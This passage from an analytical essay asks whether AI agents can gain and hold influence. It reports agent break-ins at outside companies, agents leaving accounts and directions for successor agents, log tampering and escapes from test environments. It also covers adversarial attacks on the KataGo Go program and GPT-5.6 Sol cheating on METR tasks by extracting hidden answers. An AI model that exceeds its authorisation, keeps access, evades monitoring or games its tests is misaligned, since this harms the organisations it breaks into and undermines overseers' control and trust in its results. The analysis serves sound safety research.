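The agents gained very little, but one posted public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, helped remove what the agents had left.

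AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full ability. By mistake, some prompts also led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its rules. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic later reviewed this case too and found that Mythos 5 was "very difficult to shift" away from the attack once it had begun, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model continued even after being told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. An agent this persistent may try many routes to influence, but it is also easier to notice. Mythos 5 had to fool the maintainer only once, but its repeated attempts gave the maintainer more reasons for suspicion.

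### Other cases, including those since October

The Associated Press timeline also records that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests in May, a Meta model broke into another company, and an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal in June. The portal held aggregate health statistics, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. Agents that may have come from OpenAI also tried and failed to break into websites of the US Education Department and the Canadian national archives.

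The number of incidents is hard to interpret. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many are probably minor. For example, Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Mythos 5 tried to get data from a state agency without paying the usual fee. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested this claim yet, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure doesn't refer to successful attacks.

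The lawsuit also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If this is accurate, an agent can keep its access after it is detected, until someone acts on the alert.

In late October, the security startup Cathedral said that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access. This is some evidence that agents can gain such access outside the big developers' own tests, although a security company benefits from publicising such a result.

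Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that a security researcher was testing an AI tool called ARTEX when it left its test environment and got into the systems of WorkOS, an American software company. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a system. By then the tool had finished downloading customers' contact details and records of sales and support conversations. The researcher came forward, said it was an accident, and deleted the data.

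The table compares the main cases by stage. It lists OpenAI's systems separately from Hugging Face's because the agents kept access to the two for very different lengths of time.

| Case | Acquiring | Holding | Exercising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI | Internet access, a message board, administrator rights | Nearly eight weeks with interruptions; regained on the day of a clean-up | Organised a large group of agents and reached other companies |
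| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Code run on 41 workers, credentials, five datasets | About two and a half days | No improvement in test scores |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | Credentials, several hundred rows of data, code run on 15 systems | About an hour for the published software; otherwise unclear | Reached more of one company's systems |
| Agents in AISI's tests | Online accounts | Up to three days; later agents reused them | Failed to get malicious code approved |
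| ARTEX at WorkOS | Customer records | Up to five days | No known use of the data |

### Whether the agents could have stayed

These cases may show that agents are now good at gaining access but not at keeping it. They got into well-run technology companies, but where the length of their access to outside organisations is known, it seems to have been hours or days. Agents had access inside OpenAI for weeks, but lost it soon after people understood what was happening. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI was a lack of monitoring. If he is right, agents would probably have lost access even sooner under ordinary supervision.

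The access the agents gained also fell well short of significant influence. They never had control over Hugging Face's spending, hiring or publishing.

One reply is that the agents had no reason to stay. They were pursuing test scores, and a server was no use to them once they had what they needed for the test. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a failure is evidence of inability only if the agent was trying. Anthropic's research model gave up its access voluntarily, which is not evidence about whether it could have kept that access. OpenAI's agents were not very discreet either, since they were so active in early July that they crashed the service they were using.

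This reply is right about the long term, but it doesn't fully explain what happened. An agent pursuing a test score has good reason to keep its access until the test is over. Many of the agents tried to keep theirs for days by rebuilding a message board, handing work to successors and leaving accounts for others to use. They often succeeded while nobody knew what to look for. Whether they could have kept access against people who did know is still untested, because OpenAI and AISI stopped the runs and so didn't need to outwit the agents.

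This dependence on the developer's computers seems to me a more important limit than a lack of motive.

An agent can use passwords to another company's servers only while it is running. To keep running after its developer tries to shut it down, it would have to run on computers the developer doesn't control, which is the ability METR was looking for in 2023. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out of the test environment, and AISI says no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. OpenAI's agents probably came closest, since they had administrator access to a research cluster when the company began shutting them down, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe any attempt to copy the model elsewhere.

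The published cases may also understate how long agents can hold access, because an agent that nobody notices won't appear in them. This problem is smaller for agents that developers run themselves, since developers can search records of past runs, as Anthropic did. Those records are imperfect evidence, though, as Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. For agents that criminals run, there may be no records to search.

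Researchers also disagree about how much the incidents show about agents acting on their own. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In her view, people built agents to find weaknesses in software and put them in flawed or permissive test environments, and the agents did what they were asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives more weight to the fact that agents from several developers chose routes that nobody had authorised. Both points seem correct. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to assume that the agents had aims of their own. Because the agents came from several developers, the ability to gain access is also unlikely to be limited to one company's models.

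Agents may be even worse at using influence than at keeping it. In the cases here, they mostly used access to get more access. The agents at Hugging Face gained extensive access but used it to solve a problem that didn't exist, because they misunderstood how the scorer worked. Access can be valuable to someone with a plan for using it. Human criminals make money from stolen access by demanding ransoms or selling data.

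## Could the successes be luck?

A few AI agents have been involved in very large gains. In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal became linked to a cryptocurrency fortune, and in 2026 the developer of a forecasting agent turned $35 into almost $2 million on a prediction market. Chance can make such results look like skill in three ways. If many agents try and the press reports only the winners, the winners look skilled even when none of them is. Someone who sees a single run may assume the result is typical of the agent. And in a very favourable setting, almost any agent would do well.

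### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal in 2024 by training Llama, a language model from Meta, on his conversations with another model, Claude Opus. From June it posted on the social network X, often dozens of times a day, about forests, the future of AI, and an obscene image from the early internet that it treated as a kind of religion. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that Truth Terminal can browse the web and open applications but can't post without Ayrey. He looks through its possible replies and tries to choose the one that best represents the model's intent.

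At first Truth Terminal had only a few dozen followers. The journalist Burt Helm reports that its audience grew after Marc Andreessen, a well-known technology investor, followed it and began joking with it. The agent's clearest achievement was probably getting money from Andreessen by asking for it. In July it told him that it needed money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey. The Defiant reports that it also pitched him a future cryptocurrency of its own. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin, which he described as an unconditional research grant, according to CryptoSlate's *Autonomous AI agent earns $500,000 in crypto after spurring memecoin movement*.

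Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) explains that the bot had only endorsed a cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, although a story spread in October that it had created the coin. An anonymous account had replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a new "memecoin", or cryptocurrency based on a joke. Ayrey says he asked the model several times whether it endorsed the coin, got an endorsement in essentially every answer, and approved the post.

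Traders then sent the bot large amounts of GOAT. Memecoin investors often make such gifts to public figures, hoping the recipient will promote the coin and raise its price. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), which tracked the bot's wallet, reports that it held 1.93 million GOAT by mid-October, worth about $635,000. Another user had even prompted the bot to create the wallet.

A month after its launch, the coin's total value passed $1 billion. By October 2025 it was about $80 million, more than 90% below the peak. Walker gives two figures for the highest value of the bot's own holdings, about $50 million and more than $66 million. Both probably overstate how much money the holdings could have raised, because selling that much of a joke currency would have lowered its price. Ayrey is setting up a non-profit to own the wallets until the law lets an AI own property. When hackers took over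 his personal X account, he and his team worked on security and moved the bot's assets to a safer wallet.

The agent wrote the posts, asked for a grant and endorsed a coin. An investor, a stranger and many traders took most of the other steps, and people still hold the money. Much of this account comes from Ayrey, and Walker warns that many of the details are hard to confirm.

Investors were also unusually eager to buy anything connected with AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), in *This artist just made a memecoin that skyrocketed to a $77 million*, describes how an Australian artist created a coin in 2023 mostly by following advice from GPT-4, which was then a chatbot. The coin's total value reached $77 million. If a chatbot's advice was enough to achieve that, a coin's price is very weak evidence about the abilities of the AI behind it.

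### How much one success shows

Nobody knows how many similar bots people released in 2024 and then forgot about. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of getting rich. About ten will, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. A reporter who interviewed only those ten would probably hear a convincing explanation for each success, although all 1,000 agents were equally good.

Now suppose that 5% of the agents are skilled and succeed 20% of the time, while the rest succeed 1% of the time. The 50 skilled agents will produce about 10 successes and the other 950 will produce about 9.5. The probability that a successful agent is skilled is therefore

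$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.51$$

One success raises the probability that an agent is skilled from 5% to 51%. If the same agent succeeds again in an independent attempt, the probability rises to about 95%, because two of the 50 skilled agents would be expected to succeed twice, compared with fewer than 0.1 of the other 950.

The second attempt has to be independent, though. Truth Terminal received many gifts after its first, but the later ones came largely because it was already famous. If fame makes further success equally likely for skilled and unskilled agents, a second success adds no information and the probability stays at 51%. A better test would restart the same model under a new name, without its followers or money.

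Unreported failures also affect the estimate. If the agent succeeded in only one of ten attempts, the probability that it is skilled is about 13%, but someone who heard only about the success would put it at 51%. The probability also depends on how common skilled agents are. If only one agent in 200 is skilled, the probability that an agent is skilled is 9% after one success and 67% after two.

### Three successes in ten runs

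A single run provides very little evidence about how often an agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds in three of them, the natural estimate is 30%, but the results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An agent at the bottom of that range would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and one at the top would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The range shrinks slowly with more runs. Even 30 successes in 100 runs leave a range of 21% to 40%.

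One version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time. But an agent typing random commands would practically never complete a 32-step attack, so even one success is strong evidence of skill. The small number of runs leaves only the success rate uncertain. An agent is far more likely to succeed by chance with a memecoin or a large bet, so one such success doesn't establish skill.

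### Why the biggest winners may not be the most skilled

*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows that the agents with the most extreme success may not be the best, even when skill matters. In one of its models, each success makes the next more likely, as when a popular account attracts followers because it is popular. Most agents have close to average skill and a few are excellent. The excellent ones already succeed nearly every time, so this effect can't help them much. But a moderately skilled agent with a lucky start can reach a score it normally couldn't, and since there are so many more moderately skilled agents, they make up most of the top group. In a second model, random noise has a similar effect.

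Whether this applies depends on the kind of luck involved. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, use a simple model in which half the firms have a skill of 1, half have a skill of 0, and performance is skill plus luck. One can use it to calculate how likely an agent with a given score is to be one of the skilled half:

| Score | Chance of being skilled if luck follows a normal curve | Chance of being skilled if luck has a long tail |
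|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 50.5% |

If skill adds 1 point to an agent's score and luck supplies the rest, a skilled agent needs 9 points of luck to score 10, and an unskilled agent needs 10. Under a normal curve, 9 points of luck are about 13,000 times as likely as 10, so an agent that scores 10 is almost certainly skilled. With a long-tailed distribution (here, Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom), extreme luck is much more common, and 9 points are only slightly more likely than 10. An agent that scored 2 is then more likely to be skilled than one that scored 100.

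For longer survival to suggest less skill, luck also has to persist. Denrell and colleagues simulated groups of 50 firms in which the worst tenth dropped out every period. When each firm drew its luck once from a long-tailed distribution and kept it, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When the firms drew new luck every period, this pattern disappeared even with a long-tailed distribution, because each period was then a separate test.

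With memecoins, one lucky break can plausibly have a very large, lasting effect, because one investor's attention can multiply an account's audience many times over, and the larger audience then attracts more people. So Truth Terminal's fortune is probably weaker evidence of skill than a much smaller but steady income from unrelated customers would be. This kind of luck is much less of a worry for the persuasion experiments, because each conversation was with a new person and no single conversation could change the average much.

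There is some evidence of the same pattern among people. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a study that compared the cognitive test scores of 49,000 Swedish men with their later earnings. Average scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off and fell slightly at the very top. This fits the models, although such tests don't measure motivation or social skills, which may matter more for high earners.

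### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments separate skill from luck much better than wealth does, because each entrant answers many questions and a program scores every answer. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that someone who correctly predicts a big hit may be a worse forecaster than someone who doesn't. For example, a person who expects every new product to be a hit will catch all the real ones, but a tournament would also count their false alarms.

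When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, professional forecasters were ahead of AI. Metaculus projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The professionals also came out ahead in its tournament that spring, which scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Metaculus allows no human involvement in the bots' forecasts and only one prize-eligible bot per user, so a developer can't enter many bots and advertise only the best.

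The scores compare each bot with the other entrants on the same questions, so an easy set of questions doesn't help anyone. Metaculus reports that the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. So their order could be mostly chance. Eleven of Metaculus's own bots used the same model with different search tools, and their scores were close enough that noise could explain any differences.

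However, luck is a poor explanation for how well the top ten did as a group. Assuming these are 95% intervals, the luckiest of 173 equally good bots would be expected to finish about 6 points above average. The tenth-place bot finished more than twice as far above average.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions covered subjects as different as the price of oil, a hantavirus outbreak and restrictions on data centres. If one entrant in 20 were an AI and the AIs were no better than anyone else, AIs would take at least three of the top five places only about 0.1% of the time.

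It's less certain that the winner was the best of the AIs. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The startups' extra data and methods may not help much, or Liang may have had a good season. His bot was also leading a separate AI-only contest with a larger prize, which makes luck less likely. The startup Preseen, by contrast, came third in the spring cup and missed the top five in the next one.

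The cup also isn't a strict comparison with the best human forecasters, who may not have entered. Its scoring rewarded those whose forecasts were closest for longest, which probably favours an agent that can monitor every question all day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares cup results to exhibition matches for similar reasons. It gives more weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's finding in July that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a separate set of questions. Agents from several developers have now done well in several contests, so although luck may partly explain the rankings, it is very unlikely to explain the agents' general forecasting ability.

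An agent trying to gain influence would also have to predict what would happen if it took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts think the AIs have improved but are still worse than the best humans.

### From $35 to $1.94 million

One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. If every bet were fair, no betting strategy would have more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this.

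This would be conclusive if he had been picked in advance, but the press picked him because he had won. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. If a million of them had each gambled $35 to try to reach a sum like his, up to 18 could have succeeded by luck. His return was only the sixth best in Kalshi's history.

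Far fewer people have probably tried this, and fees make it harder, so skill is still the more likely explanation. The individual bets would be better evidence than the final balance, since a steady gain over hundreds of unrelated bets is much harder to get by chance than a few huge wins. The developer also used the AI as a tool, so it's unclear how much of the skill was the AI's. Another startup, FutureSearch, gained much less, 6% in about three months, on the $100,000 that its AI helps to invest on Kalshi.

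Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a company that claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. The article says this alone could be luck, but that the company also reports beating Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Most of these claims come from founders who sell forecasts. Success in three markets would be more convincing than success in one, provided the company hasn't also tried others and failed.

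### When luck is a poor explanation

The case against luck is strongest where researchers chose the tasks in advance and published the failures. AI models out-persuaded every group of humans across thousands of conversations. On METR's tasks, agents' time horizons have grown for years, across models from different companies. Either result would be very unlikely without a real improvement in ability. The break-ins at outside companies are a more selective sample, but agents from several developers managed them, and an agent is very unlikely to take over a server by luck.

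Bad luck can also hide skill, and it may explain part of the losses at Luna's shop and Mona's café. The agents' many specific mistakes are better evidence against their skill than the losses are, because each decision about bread or book prices was a separate test.

An agent's success also may not be just luck, even if each attempt was unlikely to work. In the example of 1,000 agents with a 1% chance each, the ten winners were only lucky, but if one person owned all 1,000, they could be almost certain of having a winner. The same is true of a single agent that makes many attempts. Finding opportunities that take few resources to try, trying many of them and noticing which ones work is a skill that many human investors and entrepreneurs rely on. Truth Terminal's dozens of posts a day may have been a crude version of this, since each post was another chance for a rich stranger to notice it.

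This strategy only works if the agent can afford its failures. If an attempt costs $500 and one in a hundred brings in $50,000, the agent breaks even. The attempts must also be independent, and copies of the same model may well make the same choices. If 1,000 copies all buy the same coin, they will get rich or lose their money together, and the chance that any of them succeeds is still 1%. Big opportunities also come up much less often than small ones. An agent can post hundreds of jokes in a week, but a company might appoint a new chief executive only once in several years.

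## Do agents succeed by understanding or by narrow shortcuts?

An agent that succeeds in run after run isn't just lucky, but its skill may depend on something that happens to be true of the test. A commuter who has memorised one route can get to work as quickly as one who knows the whole city, but only the second can find another way when a road is closed. The memorised route is a narrow shortcut, a rule that works in the conditions where it was learned and fails when they change. The commuter who knows the city has what AI researchers call a world model, and can use it to predict the results of actions they have never tried.

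An agent that understands its task and one that relies on narrow shortcuts can both succeed while conditions stay the same, so a good record doesn't show which kind an agent is. But an agent that gained influence would often face changed conditions, partly because of its own success. Rivals would copy it, and platforms might rewrite their rules. So the difference matters a great deal, and the evidence on which kind of skill agents have is mixed.

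### A hole in a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played many games against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see what it would play.

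The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, but a simple rule blocked it. The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program. This attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

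This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so it didn't win by playing better Go in general. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned its strategy and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The attacker also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

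KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when they trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, it won 92% of games with only a slight variant of the same trick.

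The new KataGo had in effect trained on the questions of its own test, so anyone who judged it by its games against the original attacker would have wrongly concluded that the vulnerability was fixed. Something similar happens when a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model's score on the old questions rises by much more than its ability to answer new ones.

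Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The amount of search is the number of search steps KataGo took before each move.

| Defence | Search per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
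| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new trick that didn't involve a ring, and the other four results came from variations on the ring. Human players see only subtle differences between these variations, and an experienced player can easily explain to a novice how to defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. It had apparently learned to judge whether stones are safe in a way that works for nearly all the shapes that arise when it plays itself, and it never faced an opponent that built rings on purpose.

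The defences did make attacks harder, and the two that involved training against attacks were good at stopping those particular attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability. Their tests date from 2024, so a better defence may exist by now. Still, Go is an easy case for the defender, because the rules never change and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was also better evidence of skill than any current agent has in business or politics, yet the vulnerability didn't show up in it.

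### Why a general agent must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that shortcuts alone can't make an agent competent across many goals. It proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can see the full state. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ sets how far it may fall short.

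We can infer what an agent knows from its choices. Suppose we want to know how likely an agent thinks a supplier is to deliver on time, but the agent never talks about probabilities. We give it a goal that it can achieve by placing 100 orders and having either more than 60 or at most 60 arrive on time. Its first action commits it to one of these outcomes, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. We then repeat the question with other thresholds. If it chooses "more than" for every threshold up to 69 and "at most" from 70 upwards, its behaviour implies that about 70% of orders arrive on time. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, we can reconstruct the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

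If the true probability of some result is $P$ and the reconstructed one is $\hat{P}$, the error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.7 and goals of up to 100 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If it achieves only 10% of that rate, the error could be as large as 0.21. But if it achieved 10% on goals with 10,000 sub-goals, the error would be at most 0.02. So an agent that often fails at very long tasks can still need an accurate model to succeed as often as it does. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals are all one step away can be optimal without any world model, so success at very short tasks is no evidence that an agent has one.

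*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, and to environments that the agent can see only in part. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer kinds of goals than the original theorem requires.

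### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to general agents, and people disagree about whether today's agents are general. Luna, the agent running the shop in San Francisco, hasn't shown that it can achieve a wide range of goals in its neighbourhood, and its choice of stock suggests that it can't. So we can't infer from the theorem that Luna has a good model of the neighbourhood. The theorem is more useful for predicting failure, because it implies that an agent without a good model of some part of the world will fail at many long tasks there, even if it does well on a few.

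Richens and colleagues tested what happens when an agent breaks the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the researchers could still reconstruct the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging for the theorem, but an environment with 20 states is far simpler than a high street.

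The fixed probabilities are probably the least realistic assumption. A supplier who notices that an agent never complains may start delivering late, so the agent has no fixed probability to learn. Richens and colleagues also point out that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, because the agent has to know what causes what. An agent might know that a café is busy on days when it has fresh pastries. To predict what will happen if the café stops buying them, the agent needs to know whether the pastries bring in customers or the staff order more for busy days.

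The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand times, the formula allows the agent in the first example above an error of nearly 0.005, almost five times the true probability. The agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still behave as though the event never happened. KataGo seems to have failed in a similar way, since a program that almost never encounters a large ring can play superbly without being able to defend one. For an agent trying to keep influence, the rare events might include a lawsuit or a run on its bank, and it could lose everything by misjudging either.

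The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not whether the agent uses that information to plan.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also be extremely accurate at one task while learning very little about the principles behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

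Newton explained such orbits with a single law. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers gave it a small amount of extra training in which it had to predict the force on a planet. A network that already represented masses and distances correctly should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then took the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and ran software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a simpler program the true masses, positions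 and velocities and ran the software on its predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of games of Othello, a board game, then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. This suggests the networks had learned enough about the board to pick out legal moves, which was all their original training required. They did worse when a new task depended on other facts about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

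These results are compatible with the theorem, because the orbit network was excellent at one task and the theorem applies to agents that are good at many. Together, the results and the theorem suggest that a system has to understand more when its tasks are more varied. If so, success in the vending machine simulation is much weaker evidence of understanding than success at running a real shop from scratch would be.

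*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that the failure isn't built into transformers either. A transformer can learn the Newtonian model once its designers build in a few simple assumptions that don't require knowing the law in advance, for example that nearby points in space are alike and that what happens next depends on the recent past. Today's agents also differ from the orbit network because their models were trained on many descriptions of Newton's law, but being able to state a law isn't the same as applying it to an unfamiliar problem. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, even though it surely had access to the fact that eggs need cooking.

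### When an agent cheats on the test

Some shortcuts exploit the test itself. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it wasn't supposed to see.

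The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2024. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes the model isn't significantly beyond the best of its time, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. The lowest figure fits this belief. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude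 Mythos.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether someone could trust the agent to do a week of programming without cheating. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The amount of cheating may also depend on how the instructions are worded, so it might differ in another test.

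It's less clear how to count cheating when the question is about influence. An agent that finds a hidden answer file understands the computer system fairly well, even if it doesn't understand the problem it was supposed to solve. People also gain influence through loopholes, and an agent that noticed a company never reviews invoices under $500 would have found a real source of money. But many loopholes exist only because a program marks the test, and an agent trying to learn what a neighbourhood wants from a shop has no hidden answer file to find. An agent can also be wrong about the loophole, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face to satisfy a check that the scorer didn't make.

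### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games, designed to rule out memorised answers. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that humans can solve every game.

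GPT-6 Astra's results depend heavily on the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting in the standard harness, where it can carry forward only the thinking in the notes it chooses to keep. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management system, which preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Its best scores at any reasoning setting were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one using OpenAI's system.

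The second harness contains no extra information about the games, so the gap is hard to explain as a lack of understanding. Astra could evidently work out the rules, but in the standard harness it lost some of what it had worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in making its models look good, but ARC Prize measured Astra's improvement itself.

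Comparisons between models are only fair when both use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

How Astra played is better evidence of understanding than either score. It kept compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with moving guards. One predicted the guards' patrols, and another compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. Building a model, using it to predict and correcting it when it is wrong is very close to what researchers mean by having a world model. In the harness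 with OpenAI's context management, Astra at the maximum setting also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it can't have been solving the games by trying everything.

Contamination probably doesn't explain Astra's results, although it might affect scores on the public games, which anyone can play. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on those games, compared with a headline score of 7.8% that apparently comes from games ARC Prize doesn't publish. But the public games may just be easier.

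The more serious limit is that each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. Players also don't face deception. ARC Prize itself says that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Running a business for months would also strain an agent's memory much more than a puzzle game does, so the lower score in the standard harness may be a better guide to long projects than the near-perfect score. Even so, Astra quickly learned many unfamiliar games, which is evidence against the claim that current agents only follow memorised rules.

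### Whether a shortcut is enough

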